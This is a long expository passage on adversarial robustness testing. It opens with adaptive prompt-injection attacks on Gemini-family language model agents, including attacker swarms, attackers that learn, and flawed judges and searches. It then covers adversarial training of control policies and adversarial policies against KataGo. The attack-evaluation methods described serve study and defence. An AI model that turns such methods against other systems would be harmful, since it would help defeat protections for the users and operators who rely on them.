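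In the main comparison, where attackers couldn't see the target's reasoning, three older and weaker Gemini models did not defeat Gemini 4 Argon once within 150 evaluations. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could read that reasoning, resistance fell to 92 per cent, and a further run with the reasoning hidden gave 99.1 per cent. Even so, a developer who had tested only with the older models would have had good reason to think the problem nearly solved. Developers should name the attacker when they report such a result, and repeat the test when a stronger attacker becomes available.

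The attacker in the main test also could not learn between scenarios, because its list of strategies stayed fixed. When the researchers let the list grow after each success against Gemini 3.8 Flash, resistance within 150 evaluations fell from 34 per cent to 5 per cent. They did not report the same experiment against Gemini 4 Argon, so its 66 per cent may overstate its resistance.

The researchers switched off the safety classifiers and other safeguards that normally surround the Gemini models, so the results describe the models alone and do not estimate how often an attack on Google's products would succeed. A smaller experiment left the safeguards on. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker and only 25 queries per scenario, the swarm defeated Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and an older public attack program did so in 2. This experiment used a weaker attacker and fewer queries than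 the main test, so the difference between the two tests does not measure how much the safeguards contribute.

### Signs of a bad test

The easiest fault to spot is a test that allows only one attempt per scenario. With one attempt, the attack success rate would have been 1 per cent or less for all three models that Jain and colleagues tested. Any report of an attack success rate should state how many attempts were allowed and give the rate at several points as attempts accumulated, so that readers can see whether it was still rising when the test stopped.

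An unreliable automatic judge can make a defence look weaker or stronger than it is. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, it found that repeating a phrase many times earned a high score, because language models tend to continue a repetition. That score did not measure how well the defence worked. Adversarial text can fool a judge that is a language model, just as it can fool the target. Simple programmed checks can also fail, and Jain and colleagues found that theirs could miss a secret that the defender disclosed while refusing. Checking the agent's actions is safer than grading its words, and someone should read a sample of the failures as well as the successes.

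When a defence is tested against an adaptive attacker, the hardest fault to see from outside is that the attacker's search never received a signal. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, October 2026) presented a training method that lowered the success rate of static attacks on one model from 39.5 to 1 per cent on AgentDojo. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack based on reinforcement learning, but for most combinations of model and defence its reward stayed at exactly zero, so the reward could not be used to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. They limited their claims to static attacks, writing that a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

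A flat reward early in a search can also be temporary. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained scored poorly at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and improved quickly from there. A tester who had stopped early would have judged the defence robust. Testers can check the search by running it on the agent with the defence removed. If it also fails there, and other attacks are known to defeat the undefended agent, the problem is in the search. If it succeeds there but gets no reward once the defence is restored, the tester can start from attacks written by people, reward partial progress, or try another search method before drawing any conclusion.

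## Training control policies against altered observations

A control policy chooses actions based on sensor readings, so an attacker who alters only those readings can cause bad actions. For example, a walking robot's policy might use measurements of its joint angles and speeds. If an attacker shifts those measurements slightly, the policy may choose a movement that suits a posture other than the robot's actual one.

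Researchers studying this attack usually assume that the attacker knows the true state and can alter every observation. Few real attackers have that much access, but the assumption is still useful because a policy that withstands the worst alteration of a given size also withstands ordinary sensor error of that size.

### The state-adversarial model

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process models the loop of states, actions and rewards in which a control policy learns. The new model adds an attacker and, for each true state *s*, a set *B*(*s*) of observations that the attacker may show the agent.

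At each step, the attacker picks an observation *ŝ* from *B*(*s*). The agent draws an action *a* from π(*a*|*ŝ*), the probabilities its policy assigns after seeing *ŝ*. The environment then moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*), which depends on the true state *s*. In most experiments, *B*(*s*) contains every observation in which each reading is within ε of its true value. For the simulated robots below, ε lies between 0.05 and 0.15, with all readings rescaled to a common range.

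For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the worst attacker satisfies

*V*(*s*) = min over *ŝ* in *B*(*s*) of Σₐ π(*a*|*ŝ*) Σₛ′ *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)]

*R* is the reward and γ is the discount factor. This is the usual formula for evaluating a policy, with an added minimum over the attacker's choices. The right-hand side includes the value of later states, so the worst-case attacker plans ahead and may pass up causing the agent a small loss now to steer it towards a larger one later.

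An attacker can also change which policy is best. Without an attacker, there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state example in which an attacker makes such a policy choose the wrong action in every state and get no reward, while a policy that acts at random still gets some. They also proved that under attack there may be no single policy that is best in every state. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower model in which the attacker's alterations never change which action is best. In that model, the best policy without an attacker is also the best policy against one, although training may fail to find it.

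### Finding the worst attacker by reinforcement learning

When the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's action is to choose a false observation, and its environment is the real environment and the agent together. When the agent receives a reward *r*, the attacker receives −*r*.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained attackers in this way with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The attacker's network outputs a change to the observation, which a program trims to fit the limit. The agent acts on the altered observation, and the algorithm updates the attacker's weights using the negative of the agent's reward. Later papers call this attack SA-RL. The attacker doesn't need the agent's weights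 but must be able to run the agent many times while observing the true states and the rewards. The method can in principle find the worst attacker, but a neural network only approximates it, and the result depends on the training settings.

In a later attack, PA-AD, a learned component decides in which direction to push the agent's action, and a numerical calculation finds the change to the observation that pushes it that way (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*). This makes agents that play from images easier to attack, because learning to choose among actions is much simpler than learning to choose every pixel. The calculation uses the policy's gradient, so PA-AD needs white-box access.

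### A perfect policy led into traps

The 2021 paper includes a small gridworld in which the attack works without relying on a flaw in a neural network. The agent gains 1 for reaching a target, which ends the game, and loses 1 each time it enters a trap. The researchers computed the best move for every cell exactly and stored the moves in a table. The attacker could only report a cell directly above, below, left or right of the true one.

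Without an attacker, the agent went straight to the target. Under the optimal attacker, it repeatedly entered a trap and never reached the target. For example, suppose a trap is immediately to the agent's left, and the correct move from the cell above the agent is also left. If the attacker reports that the agent is in the cell above, the agent moves left into the trap. The paper gives the agent's reward as minus infinity, which is the total without discounting. With the example's discount factor of 0.9, the total cannot fall below −1/(1 − 0.9), or −10.

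Making the policy less sensitive to its input would not solve this problem. A policy that always takes the same action in neighbouring cells is immune to one-cell shifts, but because all the cells are connected through their neighbours, it would have to take the same action everywhere.

Memory can help, because an agent that remembers its earlier observations and moves can work out that an observation is false. Zhang and colleagues used a planning program to compute a policy with eight internal memory states, and the policy earned close to the maximum reward. However, the program planned against one known attacker, so the result doesn't show how the policy would perform against a new attacker trained to defeat it.

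### Training against a learned attacker

Early attempts to defend agents by altering their observations during training failed. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary PPO agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and measured an average return of 3,168 without attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. When they attacked the agent in half of its training steps, its return fell to 174 without attack and 42 under attack. Even the fairly weak attack they used in training made learning unstable.

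The 2021 paper introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which trains a stronger attacker alongside the agent. The agent first plays against the current attacker and updates its policy. That policy then stays fixed while the attacker plays against it and updates, and the two steps repeat until training ends. The researchers also gave some agents a recurrent network, which retains information about past observations and actions.

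ATLA's main advantage is that the agent learns to plan for attacks. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. A policy that merely reacts less to small changes in its input would not learn to take the longer route.

ATLA roughly doubles the number of environment steps because the agent and the attacker each need their own runs. Nakanishi and colleagues propose avoiding the extra runs by calculating the attacker from the agent's value estimates, since the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. Used on its own, ATLA also performed poorly with many sensor readings. On Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 readings, an ATLA agent without memory scored 33 under the strongest attack, compared with 2,511 for an agent trained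 with the penalty method SA-Reg.

### Penalising changes in action

Penalty methods don't need an attacker during training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write them in a common form,

*L* = *L*(task) + λ *L*(robust)

where the first term is the ordinary training loss, the second measures how easily altered observations can change the agent's behaviour, and the weight λ sets the balance. The methods differ in the second term.

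SA-Reg, from the 2020 paper, penalises the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any allowed observation could cause in each state the agent visits. Calculating this change exactly is hard. One solution is convex relaxation, which uses a simpler approximation of the network to calculate limits that the network's output cannot exceed for any allowed input. Training then reduces the resulting upper limit on the change.

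**Radial** takes account of whether a change is harmful. It uses the same kind of limits to build a pessimistic version of the policy, which gives good actions their lowest possible probability and bad actions their highest. It then minimises the ordinary training loss for that version.

**WocaR-RL** adds a second value function, which estimates the return if an attacker forces the worst action it can at every later step. Training favours actions with a high estimate. Like ATLA, WocaR-RL considers long-term consequences, but it learns the estimate from runs without an attacker.

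Training with penalties takes little time. Andam and colleagues trained agents with each of the three methods in 2.2 to 2.5 hours. But a heavier penalty does not always produce a more robust agent. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found that no SA-Reg weight produced a Hopper agent that matched their best ATLA agents under attack, and the largest weight reduced the normal return to 1,436. On all four robots, their most robust agents combined ATLA, memory and SA-Reg.

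### What the bound on lost return guarantees

Penalising changes in action makes sense only if small changes lead to small losses. Andam and colleagues proved that

*J*(π) − *J*(π under attack) ≤ [2*R*ₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)²] × *D*

Here *J* is the expected discounted return and *R*ₘₐₓ is the size of the largest possible reward in one step. *D* is the largest change in action probabilities that the attacker can cause in a state, averaged over the states the policy visits when not under attack. Each change is a total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. The formula includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ) that the 2020 paper mistakenly left out of one term.

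With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in brackets is 2/0.01², or 20,000. (The 2020 formula gives 19,802, so the mistake makes little difference here.) If the attacker changes the action probabilities by only 0.01 on average, the bound on the loss is 200. This adds no information, because returns in this setting must lie between −100 and 100, so the loss can't exceed 200 anyway. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, *D* would have to be 0.0005 or less.

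The bound is more useful as a guide to training. Andam and colleagues derived similar bounds for Radial and WocaR-RL, and both bounds contain SA-Reg's penalty as an extra term, which is a reason to combine the methods. In their experiments, adding SA-Reg to either method raised the return under every attack.

They also used the bounds to adjust λ automatically. Their RaC ("robustness as a constraint") methods set a limit on the estimated loss, such as 20 per cent of the normal return, and raise λ whenever the estimate exceeds it. The practical version drops some terms and uses the largest reward seen in recent runs as *R*ₘₐₓ, so it does not guarantee that the loss stays within the limit. One Hopper agent trained with a 20 per cent limit lost 43 per cent of its return under attack.

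### Returns under learned attacks

The table gives average returns in the order normal / under SA-RL / under PA-AD. The figures come from Zhang and colleagues (2021, before PA-AD existed), Li and colleagues (2025) and Andam and colleagues (2026). Walker2d and HalfCheetah are simulated two-legged robots. All three robots earn reward mainly by moving forward, so a negative return on HalfCheetah usually means the attacker made it run backwards.

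| Test | Defence | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | 3,167 / 636 / – | 4,472 / 1,086 / – | 7,117 / −660 / – |
| 2021 | SA-Reg | 3,705 / 1,076 / – | 4,487 / 2,908 / – | 3,632 / 3,028 / – |
| 2021 | ATLA, memory and SA-Reg | 3,291 / 1,772 / – | 3,842 / 3,663 / – | 6,157 / 5,058 / – |
| 2025 | None | 3,081 / 79 / 823 | 4,662 / 719 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 / −69 |
| 2025 | SA-Reg | 3,518 / 1,476 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 3,356 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 / 1,551 |
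| 2026 | SA-Reg | 3,555 / 1,129 / 1,141 | 6,129 / 401 / 591 | 4,903 / 3,940 / 3,797 |
| 2026 | Radial | 3,487 / 888 / 937 | 3,114 / 792 / 824 | 4,054 / 4,037 / 4,033 |
| 2026 | WocaR-RL | 3,317 / 761 / 727 | 6,403 / 257 / 284 | 5,666 / −89 / 51 |
| 2026 | Radial and SA-Reg | 2,877 / 1,054 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 4,118 / 3,977 | 5,272 / 4,620 / 4,780 |
| 2026 | WocaR-RL and SA-Reg | 3,147 / 1,280 / 1,218 | 4,800 / 4,470 / 4,466 | 4,786 / 4,469 / 4,458 |
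| 2026 | RaC-Radial | 2,617 / 1,487 / 1,525 | 5,585 / 4,845 / 4,644 | 5,903 / 3,728 / 4,510 |

Training against altered observations helps. The undefended agents lost at least three quarters of their return under the SA-RL attack, while the best defended agents kept most of theirs on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Hopper remains largely unsolved, since every agent in the table lost more than 40 per cent of its return there. The averages also include bad runs. For example, RaC-Radial's average return of 4,845 on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 1,791.

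Comparisons between the tests are much less reliable, because the researchers chose their agents differently. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each defence and reported the one with median robustness, and Li and colleagues reported median performance over 17. Andam and colleagues reported the agent that did best under attack, which shows what a thorough search can achieve but overstates what a single training run is likely to produce. Different versions of a method can also share a name. WocaR-RL in the 2026 rows has no SA-Reg penalty unless the table lists one, whereas the version that Li and colleagues tested includes a similar penalty. That version's worst return on HalfCheetah was 2,270, compared with −89 without the penalty.

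### How many attackers to train

The strength of a learned attack depends on how well it was trained, so researchers train many attackers against each agent, with different settings, and report the agent's lowest return. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers per agent in 2021. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers per agent, made up of 600 SA-RL attackers, 1,296 PA-AD attackers and 432 of an older type called Robust Sarsa, which learns a value function for the agent and uses its gradient to find harmful observations.

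Adding attackers can lower the minimum return but cannot raise it, so testing against only a few tends to make a defence look better than it is. The size of this effect is unknown, because neither paper reports how one agent's return fell as the number of attackers grew. The returns for SA-Reg on Walker2d, 2,908 in 2021 and 401 in 2026, come from different agents, so the gap between them does not measure the effect.

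There is better evidence that the kind of attacker matters. In 2021 a HalfCheetah agent with memory but no defence earned a reward of 2,899 under the strongest of 30 Robust Sarsa attackers and −886 under SA-RL. Li and colleagues' SA-Reg agent on Walker2d earned 3,356 under SA-RL but only 997 under PA-AD. The newer attack is not always stronger, since the combined ATLA agent did worse under Robust Sarsa than under the newer SA-RL on both Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

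A defender should therefore use several kinds of attack and report the agent's lowest return after, for example, 10, 100 and 1,000 attackers. Tests of language model agents should report success rates at several numbers of attempts for the same reason. This takes considerable computation. A full set of attackers against one agent took Andam and colleagues about 1,382 hours of processor time.

### Certified policies

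A certified policy has a proof that altering its observations within a stated limit can change its output by at most a stated amount. Convex relaxation can provide such proofs. For agents that choose from a list of actions, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 the action certification rate, the share of actions during play that no attack within the limit could have changed.

An agent with a low certification rate may still be hard to attack. One of their agents for the video game Pong won by the maximum 21 points both normally and under a gradient attack, yet its certification rate was zero. Convex relaxation overestimates how much the network's output can change, so a proof may fail even where no successful attack exists.

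CROP (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) obtains certificates by averaging the agent's action values over many copies of each observation, each with random noise added. This average changes only gradually as the observation changes, so if the best action leads the next best by a wide enough margin, no alteration below a calculable size can reverse their order. CROP can also calculate a lower limit on the return of a whole run. Because the averages are estimated from samples, these certificates hold only with high probability.

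Certificates also cover only alterations of the stated size and kind, and noise strong enough to certify large alterations can hide details that the agent needs. They cannot cover every situation, because an agent that brakes in some and accelerates in others has to switch somewhere, and near that point a small alteration can change its choice. If 99 per cent of actions in a 1,000-step run have certificates, an attacker can concentrate on the other ten, and one bad action at the wrong moment may be enough for the attack to succeed. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, a certificate limits how far each action can move, but as the calculation above shows, that limit may reveal little about the return.

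### The cost to normal performance

An agent trained only against the worst attacker may perform badly when nobody attacks. Li and colleagues compared this kind of training with ordinary PPO. Without an attack, its returns were lower than PPO's by 32 per cent on Hopper, 56 per cent on Walker2d, 72 per cent on HalfCheetah and 68 per cent on Ant. Under the strongest attack, its returns were higher on all four tasks, for example 1,079 compared with −213 on HalfCheetah.

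They argue that the cause is the training process, not a conflict between the two goals. Under a very strong attacker, many of the changes that would eventually lead to a better policy lower the agent's return at first, so training settles on a cautious but poor policy. In a small two-state example, this happened to about a third of the starting policies. Their alternative, BARPO, trains against an attacker that tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible rather than minimise its return, and mixes in some ordinary training. On HalfCheetah, the resulting agent earned 4,837 without an attack, close to the undefended agent's 5,048, and 3,181 under the strongest attack.

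The strength of the training attack also matters. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that HalfCheetah agents trained at one fixed strength resisted mainly attacks of that strength. Varying the strength at random gave broader protection. They got the best results by adjusting the strength to the situation, so that a chosen share of the normal return always remained achievable. For instance, an agent on a narrow bridge would face only mild attacks, because it learns nothing if crossing is impossible. Their main tests used a gradient attack, so it is unclear how these agents would perform against SA-RL or PA-AD.

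Whether a defence is worth the loss of normal performance depends on how often attacks occur. In the 2021 test on HalfCheetah, the SA-Reg agent's return was 3,485 points lower than the undefended agent's in normal runs and 3,688 points higher under the strongest attack. Judged by average return alone, it beats the undefended agent only if attacks affect more than about 49 per cent of runs. The agent that combined ATLA, memory and SA-Reg lost much less normal return, and it does so once attacks affect about 15 per cent of runs. For a real robot the threshold could be far lower, since a single fall may do more harm than many slow runs.

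### Filtering observations without retraining

An owner who cannot retrain a policy can try to clean its observations with a filter before it acts on them. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested such filters on six agents in a simulated moon landing and a motorway driving task. They scored each agent by averaging its return over several attack strengths and dividing by its normal return, so a score of 1 means no loss.

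On the landing task, the most useful filter replaced each observation with the average of the last three, which raised one agent's score under a gradient attack from 0.59 to 0.75. On the driving task, the attacks had barely affected one agent, but the same filter lowered its score from 1.00 to about 0.54. A detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones lowered that agent's score to about 0.16. An owner should therefore measure a filter's effect on normal performance before testing it against any attack.

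The successes are also less certain than the failures, because Mohan and colleagues tested the filters only against static attacks, which they calculated from the policy without considering the filter. An attacker trained with SA-RL could treat the filter as part of the agent and learn to spread a false reading over several steps. Averaging three observations would do little to remove it.

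## Training game-playing agents against hostile opponents

An attacker who cannot alter an agent's sensor readings may still be able to influence what the agent observes by acting within its view. Other drivers can't add noise to a car's camera image, for example, but they can choose where to drive. In a game, the agent observes its opponent's moves, and an adversarial policy exploits this using only legal moves. Researchers call the targeted agent the victim.

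### Losing to an opponent that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that controlled simulated robots in two-player games. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The agents had learned by self-play, practising against copies or earlier versions of each other. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games against the runner, while the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact.

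The attacker had no access to the runner's weights and only played against it. Like the SA-RL attackers, it learned by ordinary reinforcement learning against a fixed policy, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victims.

To find out why the attack worked, the researchers replaced the runner's readings of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker in 99 per cent of games, but did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. The attack therefore depended on what the runner observed. The opponent's unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the attack's success, because opponents that lay still or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of games.

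The method did not work everywhere. In a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses, the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents against two other victims. It also did poorly in a version with four-legged robots, perhaps because those victims observe fewer joint positions that an opponent can control.

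The obvious defence is to train the runner against the adversarial blocker. This cut the adversarial blocker's success to about 10 per cent, but a runner trained only this way could no longer play well against an ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both did better, though the ordinary blocker still beat it in 57 per cent of games. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversarial blockers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first had. The new blockers won by lying down and tripping the runner, so the defence had at least removed the weakness that let an opponent win without contact.

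These victims were not especially good at their games, so a much stronger agent might have resisted the attacks. Go was a good test of this because programs had far surpassed human players and each side can only make legal moves.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. Players may also pass, and the game ends when both pass.

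KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores likely continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

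Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, adapted KataGo's own training method to attack it. They could send any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but could not use its weights. The attacker started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could choose moves that a good player would punish but KataGo would not.

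An attacker that plays at random loses every game against a strong program and learns little from the result. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained their attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search.

The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing while it was behind on points, which ended the game. The attack won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, they found a more serious weakness.

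In the second attack, called the cyclic attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it doesn't detect the threat. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

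The cyclic attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware. The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, but it has learned to exploit one specific weakness in KataGo.

People can repeat the attack because it relies on a general shape rather than an exact sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the trained attacker's games. Without computer help, he then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have used the attack against several other Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF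 OpenGo. The trained attacker won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, because it modelled their replies on KataGo's.

David Wu, who created KataGo, explained the likely cause in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Rules of thumb for judging whether a group will survive work for ordinary groups but can fail when the group forms a loop. Such loops are rare in self-play, so the network has few examples to learn the exception from.

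### Training on hand-made positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker's win rate against the resulting program fell to 0 per cent.

Tseng and colleagues then retrained that attacker against the defended program, and its win rate returned to 92 per cent. The attack used 8 per cent of the computing power needed to train the defended program. The new strategy was a slight variant of the old one.

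They also found a different kind of attack, the gift attack, by starting from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned the cyclic strategy. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that recapture, and one of the attacker's apparently dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, but it had not learned to use the information in this situation.

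In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and from one of the new cyclic attacks to the training data. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen to zero, measured over 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older cyclic attacker against the May version, and it won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits by using a larger ring.

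### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Since KataGo could learn to resist any particular attack, Tseng and colleagues tried to make it learn from many. Over nine rounds, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. While KataGo was training, 18 per cent of its games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play, which helped preserve its ordinary skill.

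Playing with 256 visits, each new victim quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the attacker it was training on. It also did well against the attackers from earlier rounds. But the final attacker, which the victim had not trained against, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. All nine attackers used rings, and they differed mainly in the size of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it, which matter little to a human defender.

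That final attacker had practised for nine rounds against successive victims, an advantage a real attacker would probably lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a fresh attacker with access only to the finished victim. It started from the same early, non-cyclic version that had led to the gift attack, and found another cyclic attack. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the victim.

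The fresh attacker won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and its progress had stalled by the time training ended. This doesn't show that the victim is safe at that level. The original cyclic attacker also made little progress for several hundred days of computing time before it suddenly improved, and the final attacker from the nine rounds proves that winning attacks exist at high search.

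The defended program was also weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo beat it in 66 per cent of games when both used 4,096 visits.

### Changing the network

KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. In a comment on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested that such networks learn a local method of counting liberties that works in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. He thought this tendency, together with a shortage of examples, was probably the main cause of the weakness.

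Tseng and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which every part of the board can directly influence every other part. The program learned by playing itself and reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The cyclic attack should have failed against it if convolution were the cause, but a retrained attacker won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits.

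The result rules out convolution as a necessary cause, but a shortage of examples remains a plausible cause. An agent that practises only against itself may rarely build rings, and when it does, its opponent has the same weakness. However, the test involved one fairly small transformer, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would learn to handle rings.

### What the defences gained

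The table shows Tseng and colleagues' results for the main attackers. It lists each attacker's total training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a percentage of the victim's training compute.

| Victim | Attacker | Cost | Attacker's win rate (victim's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
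| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 9% | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker | 26% | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 5% | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

Old attacks stopped working almost completely. This has some practical value, because someone who downloads a published attacker or copies its exact strategy will probably lose to a program that has trained against it.

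The defences also raised the compute needed to beat KataGo at high levels of search. Against the original KataGo, an attacker trained with 10 per cent of the victim's compute won nearly every game at 4,096 visits. After nine rounds of defence, the fresh attacker used half that share but won almost no games at 4,096 visits. A second attacker, which started from the finished original attacker, used 9 per cent and won only 5 per cent of games at that level. The defence helped much less at low levels of search. The fresh attacker was winning over 60 per cent of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics chip), sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program.

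### Counting the cost of an attack

Tseng and colleagues propose the cost of the cheapest successful attack as a measure of robustness. For a chosen win rate *w*, the relative cost is

*R*(*w*) = (least compute that trains an attacker to win a share *w* of games) / (compute that trained the victim)

where the attacker may use no more search per move than the victim. A value near 1 is unremarkable when *w* is 50 per cent, because anyone who repeated the victim's whole training would get an equal player and win half the games. A value far below 1 shows that the victim has a weakness that is cheap to exploit. Experiments can only give an upper limit on *R*, since someone may later find a cheaper attack.

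How much compute the attack takes relative to the defence depends heavily on what the tester counts. The fresh attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, 5 per cent of the 28,296 used for the victim. But 21,681 of the victim's GPU-days went into making the original KataGo good at Go. The defence itself, including the attackers needed to train it, took about 6,600, so the attack used about a fifth as much compute as the defence.

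Attackers can also reuse earlier work. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version used 3,671 GPU-days of compute in total, but only 293 of them, less than 1 per cent of the victim's training compute, came after the researchers copied an existing attacker. Most of the compute behind the 467 per cent figure for the transformer had also gone into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. A report should therefore give the attacker's compute both from scratch and from the best public starting point.

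Learning to resist a known attack takes much less compute than finding one. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. But the defender has to do both, because preparing for many kinds of attack requires finding them first, while a real attacker needs only one that works.

### Testing a defended player

The Go experiments suggest that anyone testing an agent that faces hostile opponents should freeze the finished agent and then train at least one new attacker against it. After the nine rounds, testing the victim only against the eight attackers used in training would have made it look almost secure.

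A tester should train new attackers from several starting points, including the best published attacker, because the outcome depends on the starting point and on luck. Training from the early, non-cyclic version of the attacker produced the gift attack against one victim and a cyclic attack against another. Training from a copy of KataGo made no progress in 50 million steps. The tester should report win rates at each level of search the agent will use, along with the agent's strength against ordinary opponents.

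Someone who understands the game should then compare the new attacks with the old ones. If the new attacks are variants of the old, as most were in Go, the agent has learned particular examples but not the idea that connects them. Adding the new variant to the training data will stop that variant but probably not the next. Wu points out that the number of possible situations multiplies with the size of the groups, their liberties and the fights between them, so examples cannot cover every case. People usually need only a few examples to understand the idea. A new kind of attack, such as the gift attack, instead shows that the defender's list of weaknesses was incomplete.

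### Work since the three defences

Later work has improved Go networks, but the evidence on security remains limited. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained rings. The original cyclic attacker succeeded in 70 per cent of games against a purely convolutional network and 24 per cent against the mixed one. Both networks had learned from human games. Nobody retrained the attacker against either network, so this was a static test of the kind that KataGo's first defence had also passed.

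KataGo's developers announced a new, larger network in April 2026, and *Transformers are here*, by the Go analysis company AI Sensei, describes a more recent release based on transformers. Both announcements concern playing strength and report no test against a retrained attacker. Wu says in the interview with Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates most of the cyclic positions it used to evaluate incorrectly, but that the underlying research problem is "still unsolved".

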